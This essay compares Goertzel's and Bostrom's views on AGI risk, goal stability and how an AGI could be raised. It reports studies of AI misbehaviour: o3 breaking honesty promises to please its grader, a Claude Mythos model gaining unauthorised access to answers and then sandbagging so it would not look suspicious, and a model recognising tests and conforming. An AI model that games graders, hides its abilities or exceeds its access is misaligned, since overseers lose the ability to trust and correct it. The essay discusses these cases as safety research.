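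A model whose goal is to please the grader and one whose goal is to do what its developers intended will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

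| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents had to give the grader and the leaders conflicting preferences. Otherwise a model might have followed the grader's preference because it assumed that the developers shared it. The researchers also checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and in short programming tasks it identified the right party each time. Further tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, o3 sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

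These were unfinished versions of one model, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Still, the results support Goertzel's view that training on rewards can produce a characteristic fault. They also make his view less reassuring, because the leading developers use this kind of training.

### Testing for a treacherous turn

Bostrom also worries about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while weak and strikes once strong enough to win. Goertzel accepts that nobody can rule this out but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He suggests experimenting on weaker AIs to find out when agents turn on their makers and whether a good relationship makes this rarer. In the IEET essay, he had already proposed building artificial toddlers and robot butlers, studying their ethics, and only then deciding whether to go on to superhuman AI or pause.

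Bostrom expects trial and error to contribute little to controlling a superintelligence, because an AI that was waiting for a chance to escape control would behave well in tests.

The o3 experiment partly avoids this problem by changing a model's beliefs and watching what it does. When the later version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time. A developer who saw only that result would have thought the model fairly honest, without knowing how much its honesty depended on the reward. That dependence is one ingredient of a treacherous turn, but the experiment does not show the other, a plan to wait for power. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

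They also describe signs of concealment. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI's gpt-5.5 recognised that a conflict between grader and user was a test, and wrote the code in the user's preferred style. Goertzel was right that people could learn about treachery from weaker AIs, but the evidence so far supports Bostrom's worry more than Goertzel expected. Good results are also harder to trust when models recognise tests.

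### Who should build AGI?

Goertzel accuses Bostrom and Yudkowsky of "vanguardism", the belief that only a small group of exceptionally rational people can be trusted to build a safe superintelligence. He cites a passage in which Bostrom imagines an international project under extremely tight control. Its scientists might have to live in isolation and communicate with the outside world through a single vetted channel. Bostrom adds that, in principle, all of humanity could sponsor the project through the United Nations while one scientist did the work. Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer whom Goertzel consulted, called this "the highway to tyranny" and asked who would control the few.

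Bostrom separates doing the research from choosing its aims, and he wants many people to have a say in the aims. CEV would go further and draw on everyone's wishes. The charge of elitism is therefore stronger against Bostrom's plan for doing the research than against his view of whom it should serve. Tsegaye's question remains, though, because a government or a team of isolated scientists could ignore the aims everyone else had chosen.

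Goertzel prefers open-source AGI, whose code anyone can read, use and change. This would let people all over the world contribute technical and moral insight. It would also make several AGIs more likely to emerge and balance one another, which he guesses would be safer than having just one. He admits that a dictator or terrorist group could copy the code, but expects them to progress more slowly than the wider technical community.

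That reply is weak, because a group can copy finished code without being good at research. It is also hard to reconcile with his 2010 essay, where he was much more worried about malicious people using early AGIs for mass destruction than about an AI suddenly improving itself out of control.

Goertzel's own 2012 proposal, the "AGI Nanny," is even harder to reconcile with his politics. An AGI somewhat more intelligent than people would temporarily protect humanity from dangerous technologies while more advanced AGI emerged at a measured pace. Goertzel concedes the arrangement would be a kind of police state, but he thinks compassion and an end to material scarcity would make it very different from past ones. He also suggests the Nanny might grow out of many separate surveillance systems on the internet, without any government planning it.

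Even so, a Nanny that could stop anyone from building a dangerous technology would need enormous power, and Tsegaye could ask who controls it. It would also have to keep to its protective role and give that role up at the right time. In his dialogue with Goertzel, Muehlhauser doubted that this was possible without first working out how to keep an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself. Goertzel answered that a Nanny could be well above human intelligence without rewriting itself radically. Muehlhauser expected any advanced AI to try to improve itself, because that would help it achieve its goals. If Muehlhauser is right, Goertzel's own prediction that self-modifying AIs will leave their original goals behind would also apply to the Nanny.

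### How long should people wait?

Goertzel ends his review with a table that helps explain why he and Bostrom disagree about delay. It separates personal goals, goals for humanity, and "Cosmist" goals such as spreading life, joy and intelligence through the universe. It also separates what individuals can do themselves, what they can influence others to do, and what they would do if they could direct all of humanity.

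Someone who hopes AGI will extend their own life has a strong reason to hurry. Whether a beneficial AGI arrives in 2030 or 2300 matters greatly to Goertzel, but it may matter little to humanity as a whole. Bostrom's book is mainly about what humanity should do to secure its long-term future. Goertzel grants that slower technological development would probably be best for that purpose, but he doubts that anyone can direct humanity in this way. A person with limited influence has to consider that others may build AGI carelessly while careful developers wait.

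A recent paper by Bostrom shows how much the choice of goal matters. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

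(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the 1,400 would become 60 and the limit would fall to about 33%.

The comparison so far is between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. For many settings, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Bostrom reaches this position without sharing Goertzel's optimism about the risk, but it is close to Goertzel's complaint in 2010 that people who delay AGI out of speculative fear are in effect killing his grandmother.

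He does not present this as his overall view. In an online posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that the best timeline also depends on important factors he has left out, and that he had originally planned to analyse the effect on humanity's long-term survival. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless condemns the paper as an argument for accelerating AI.

Goertzel has long doubted that governments could slow AGI. In 2012 he told Muehlhauser that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but that banning someone else's work takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. In 2015 he added that AGI would be much harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, which countries struggle to control even though they need special materials and have little commercial use.

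By late 2026, some developers of the most advanced AI were asking for regulation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training runs. He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Goertzel had not foreseen that developers might ask for limits without either an ironclad proof or public hysteria. But Amodei opposes a general pause, and the laws he wants are still only proposals, so Goertzel could still be right about what governments will manage to do.

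Goertzel's fear of control by a few also remains relevant. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel agrees that AI has begun to improve itself, since each generation of coding agents now helps build the next. But he still argues for faster, decentralised development, including in a debate that Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

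## Goertzel's expectation that a well-raised AGI will be benevolent

Goertzel is willing to build AGI quickly partly because he expects one with the right design and upbringing to treat people well, though he doesn't guarantee it. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom in their debate, released on 19 May 2026, he joked that it was π percent, because he thinks nobody can estimate such a number rationally.

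Goertzel and Pitt describe a friendly AI as one that promotes people's joy and growth, individually and together, and respects their freedom to choose. In the debate, Goertzel extended this care to all sentient beings. By "benevolent" he does not mean obedient, or loyal to the moral views people hold today. A blend of current human values might supply an AGI's first goals, but he does not want those values to be permanent. He told Shapira that locking a superintelligence into one society's 2026 values would risk bizarre failures.

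The three values can conflict. If someone refuses a treatment that would give them another healthy century, respect for freedom favours leaving them alone, while joy and growth favour pressing them to accept. Goertzel and Pitt want the AGI to keep improving its understanding of its main goals and to balance them when they clash. Because this requires good judgment, much of their 2012 paper is about how the AGI could acquire it.

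### The 2012 programme for raising an AGI

Goertzel and Pitt argue that each of six kinds of memory supports a different part of ethics. In the table's invented examples, an AGI is playing near two children when one takes the other's toy.

| Kind of memory | What it contributes to ethics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic (past events) | Judging a situation by similar ones | It remembers how an earlier quarrel ended |
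| Sensorimotor (sensation and movement) | Feeling what others feel by mirroring them | It picks up the crying child's distress |
| Declarative (facts and principles) | Reasoning about right and wrong | It knows that taking the toy was unfair |
| Procedural (skills) | Ethical habits | It offers its own toy without stopping to think |
| Attentional (what to notice) | Spotting when ethics matters | It looks up from its game |
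| Intentional (goals) | Managing its own aims | It decides that helping matters more than winning |

A mature mind would balance all six. Teachers would therefore use stories, demonstrations and shared activities as well as stated rules, and match their lessons to the AGI's stage of development. An AGI that has not yet learned to share would learn little from a lecture on justice. At the "conventional" stage, it would understand the golden rule and the point of laws. At the "mature" stage, it would use reason to extend empathy to people and situations unlike any it had met. At the final, "enlightened" stage, it would have compassion for all sentient beings and be willing to revise even its deepest beliefs.

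Teachers would also have to follow their own rules. If a teacher praised honesty and then lied, the AGI's memory of the lie would contradict the lesson. The AGI could ask about the contradiction and perhaps learn that people sometimes tell white lies out of kindness. Teachers would explain the reasons for their praise and blame.

Worryingly, in the OpenCog version of the programme, the system would begin with a bias towards seeking its teacher's approval. Goertzel and Pitt mean this as a starting point, but the system could get stuck there, much as o3 came to side with its grader. A system that cared only about approval could still show every outward sign of the mature stage.

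Goertzel and Pitt would give the AGI a few stable top-level goals rather than copy human motivation, because people drop their goals, misjudge what they are really pursuing and often abuse power. The AGI would work out its own subgoals, and its goals would govern a significant share of what it does. They would tie each top-level goal to a network of related ideas, so that its influence might survive even if the AGI deleted the goal itself.

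Goertzel and Pitt also want the early stages of self-improvement to go slowly, with the AGI consulting people and other AGIs as it changes. A community of AGIs with similar ethics could correct a member that began to depart from them, especially if its members could inspect one another's thoughts. Goertzel and Pitt admit that this might fail if one AGI improved much faster than the rest while its values changed.

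There may be little time to raise an AGI well. Goertzel told Shapira that he expects a massive increase in capability within six to twelve months of the first human-level AGI, and that it would take that long only because the AGI might be cautious about altering itself. The AGI could learn much faster than a child, but its human teachers would still need time to notice mistakes and agree on what to do about them.

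### Do intelligence and compassion grow together?

In his October 2025 essay, Goertzel argues that intelligence and values develop together. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and tend to show more warmth. Humans tend to care about a wider range of beings than other mammals do, because their intelligence lets them empathise with creatures unlike themselves.

This is weak evidence about AGI. Nursing their young could explain much of mammals' warmth, regardless of how intelligent they are. People also use their intelligence to run factory farms. Goertzel and Pitt cite the AGI researcher Hugo de Garis, who points to humanity's exploitation of less intelligent life and concludes that a vastly superhuman mind would almost certainly not care about people. They also cite Mark Waser, who thinks friendly AI is practically inevitable because greater intelligence brings greater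 cooperation.

Goertzel gave Shapira a similar argument about cooperation. He expects superintelligences to coordinate well because agents that share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents that compete and hide things from one another. But this reason to cooperate may not extend to people, who might have little to offer a superintelligence.

Goertzel also finds language models encouraging because developers can influence their behaviour through training. This supports his case for a good upbringing more than his claim about intelligence. If developers can change a model's values without making it more intelligent, intelligence alone does not determine those values.

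*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws on Buddhist thought, goes further and treats growth in intelligence and growth in compassion as the same thing, on the grounds that a broader scope of care means a broader intellectual horizon. But a con artist can understand a victim's hopes very well without caring about the victim. The proposal would also build benevolence into the system, so it does not rely on intelligence alone.

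Goertzel told Shapira that a superintelligence might become compassionate even if it "starts off kind of nasty", but that he had tried and failed to convince himself of this. How the system starts therefore matters a great deal. He pictures an "attractor basin" of compassionate AGIs, like a bowl in which a marble released anywhere rolls to the bottom. He wants to build the first AGI well inside the basin and not experiment near its edge.

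### What a child brings to its upbringing

Goertzel, who has five children, calls future AGIs our "mind children" and compares aligning them to parenting. He told Shapira that parents could raise a child like an attack dog or raise one to be warm and compassionate. He said the second approach often works and that he did not find it very hard. Shapira objected that it is difficult to tell how much of a child's compassion was there from the start.

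Goertzel agreed that the capacity is inborn and that engineers would have to build it into an AGI. The AGI would need motivation at its core, machinery for understanding itself and others, and compassion among its top-level goals. People would then raise it by working with it on beneficial projects. He thinks this is no harder than other major feats of engineering, and that the bigger problem is getting companies and governments to pay for it.

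His answer shifts much of the burden from the parents to the designers. Parents do not have to design a child's capacity for empathy, and the 2012 paper explains why designing one might be hard. It traces human empathy to infants' physical contact with their parents and to the way people synchronise their breathing, neither of which a robot or chatbot would have. The paper also warns that a person who could outwit everyone else might discard ethics altogether. Unlike most children, a superintelligence might grow up among people who cannot restrain it.

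Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, describe more concretely what engineers might build. Their agent has needs suited to conversation, including competence, staying within legitimate bounds, and nurturing. If a user brings up something distressing, the nurturing need becomes more pressing, and the agent might choose to empathise. It puts the response into words only after making this choice. The agent tries to keep each need within an acceptable range, because an agent that maximised nurturing would be a "pathological caretaker".

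Engineers could inspect these needs and trace an action back to them, which is an advantage over a system whose motives are hidden in billions of numbers. But the agent has to estimate how well it is meeting each need. If it judged its nurturing by how calm the user sounded, it could learn to soothe people without helping them.

### The mathematics of stable goals

A good upbringing helps only if the AGI keeps its good goals while it rewrites itself. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that engineers can lock those goals in place. An AGI at or above the human level could work around a part it couldn't change, or bribe someone to change it. He also rejects having AIs monitor one another unless the monitors have good motives. The 2012 plan for a community of AGIs also depends on the AGIs having good motives,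 so it offers little backup if the whole community's upbringing fails.

He would instead give the AGI a "metagoal", a goal about how its other goals should change. In the simplest version, each change must be smaller than the last by some factor c, where c is less than 1:

size of next change < c × size of previous change

The main theorem behind this proposal is the contraction mapping theorem. A function F is a contraction if it always brings two points closer together by at least a fixed factor:

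d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y), with c < 1

Here d is the distance between two points. The theorem applies to spaces with no missing points, which mathematicians call "complete". It guarantees that F has exactly one fixed point, meaning a point that F leaves where it is, and that applying F repeatedly from any starting point leads towards it. For example, the rule "halve the number and add 1" has the fixed point 2. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and keeps getting closer to 2. Starting from 0, it also approaches 2.

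Goertzel applies this idea to the probabilities of an AGI being in various states, each of which includes its goals and memories. F describes how those probabilities change from one period to the next. He argues that the metagoal makes F a contraction on average. If so, the AGI should settle into a stable pattern in which its goals fluctuate only slightly.

He calls his proofs rough sketches and lists seven ways the argument could fail. The AGI might put too little effort into the metagoal, for instance, or find ways around it. Random events might change its goals faster than the metagoal could stabilize them. The distance measure might also miss an important change, so that the goals looked stable while the system drifted in some other respect.

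The argument also has a gap, because the metagoal alone does not make F a contraction. Suppose a kind AGI and a cruel one each make every change to their goals half the size of the one before. Neither can ever move further from its original goals than twice the size of its first change, so both obey the metagoal and stay roughly as they began. But they need not move closer together, which a contraction would require.

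If F were a contraction over all possible states, a kind AGI and a cruel one would end up with the same pattern of goals, so a good start would make no difference in the long run. Goertzel's bowl picture therefore requires a contraction that holds only among compassionate systems. Someone would then have to show that the AGI starts among them and that no shock pushes it out of that group.

Random disturbances could also carry the AGI's goals far from the original ones, because the metagoal compares its goals only with its most recent ones. Suppose disturbances keep each change at a size of 0.01. After 10,000 changes, the goals would typically be about 1 unit from where they started if the changes went in random directions, and 100 units away if they all went in the same direction. Goertzel compares his system to an oscillator with friction, but an oscillator also has a spring that pulls it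 back, and the metagoal supplies only the friction. Comparing each new set of goals with the original would supply that pull, but it would also restrict the growth that he wants.

He told Shapira that he spent much of 2025 analyzing the problem in depth, and that later work may not have these gaps. He says the analysis convinced him that a compassionate and sufficiently capable system with the right design would probably stay compassionate. A superintelligence might be able to simulate the effects of a change before making it. A system barely at the human level could not model itself or the world nearly as well, and he has no proof that its goals would be stable. He thinks the main obstacle to such a proof is the lack of a workable formal model of the human world.

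This early stage is also the one he fears most, because governments and other groups would be fighting to control AGIs that were not yet superintelligent. His best mathematical result therefore applies only after this stage, and only if the AGI is still compassionate by then.

Three days after the debate was released, Shapira agreed in *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You* that goals tend to become stable eventually. He expects them to settle on something bad for people, because nobody knows how to make them settle on something good. Goertzel can't answer this with his mathematics, since stability would preserve cruel goals as well as kind ones, so his answer has to come from the AGI's design and upbringing.

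### Stable goals or scaffolding?

Goertzel's views on goal stability have changed over the years. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008), he offered some mathematical ideas about the problem but warned that he had proved nothing. In 2012 he wanted AGI to have stable top-level goals. By 2015 he expected an AGI to leave its first goals behind like scaffolding. In 2026 he told Shapira that a beneficial superintelligence could very probably keep its goals.

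The metagoals paper describes a mind as having two drives, one to preserve itself and one to grow beyond what it was, and tries to make room for both. Besides goal stability, it considers "moderated goal evolution", in which goals may change but not too quickly. This limits how fast goals can change but not how far, so an AGI could still gradually abandon compassion.

Goertzel's positions are easier to reconcile if some goals last while others change. A doctor can give up every treatment she learned at medical school and still want her patients to recover. Goertzel may mean something like this when he says that an AGI could keep its "beneficial orientation" as it improves. But he also expects advanced minds to grow into forms that their earlier selves could not understand, so he needs a reason to think that compassion would survive that growth when so much else would not.

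### Evidence from today's AI systems

Nobody has raised an AGI, but developers do try to give language models good values. These models would support Goertzel's hopes only if their values held in situations the training never covered, and guided what the models do as well as what they say. A model might give sensible advice about ethical dilemmas but break into a company's computers when that is the quickest way to finish a task. In the 2012 paper's terms, it would have declarative knowledge of ethics without the habits or motivation to match.

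Goertzel could blame such a failure on the way developers build language models. He wants an AGI that has explicit goals and a lasting memory and keeps learning from experience, whereas developers usually fix a language model's internal settings before releasing it. Because of these differences, his design might avoid the failure, but good results from language models might also not carry over to it. Continual learning adds the risk that later experience could undo a good upbringing after testing ends.

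The two kinds of system also overlap. Goertzel expects language models to be useful parts of an AGI, and his team's experimental agent, OmegaClaw, already combines one with a symbolic memory of what it has done and why. OmegaClaw can also rewrite its own code during a conversation. He told Shapira that it sometimes misunderstands what a user wants and does "the wrong dumb thing". It has occasionally disabled itself by changing its own code.

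These failures do not test his plan for a compassionate AGI, because OmegaClaw did not yet have the motivational system he wants. He expected to add it by the end of summer 2026 and begin experiments in the autumn. The failures also look more like incompetence than bad values, but they show how easily a system that means to help can damage itself. In response, his team has OmegaClaw try changes on a copy of itself first.

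Trials on a copy should catch a change that stops the agent from working, but a gradual change in its attitudes would be harder to spot. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) gives a small example from a study of models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In a "happiness mode", OpenAI's GPT-5.1 began writing itself permission to feel glad, relax and stop. In one set of instructions, it wrote that it was not "a product on trial". No other model in the study wrote like this. GPT-5.1 also kept its original identity and added the new language around it, so a brief check of its identity could have missed the change.
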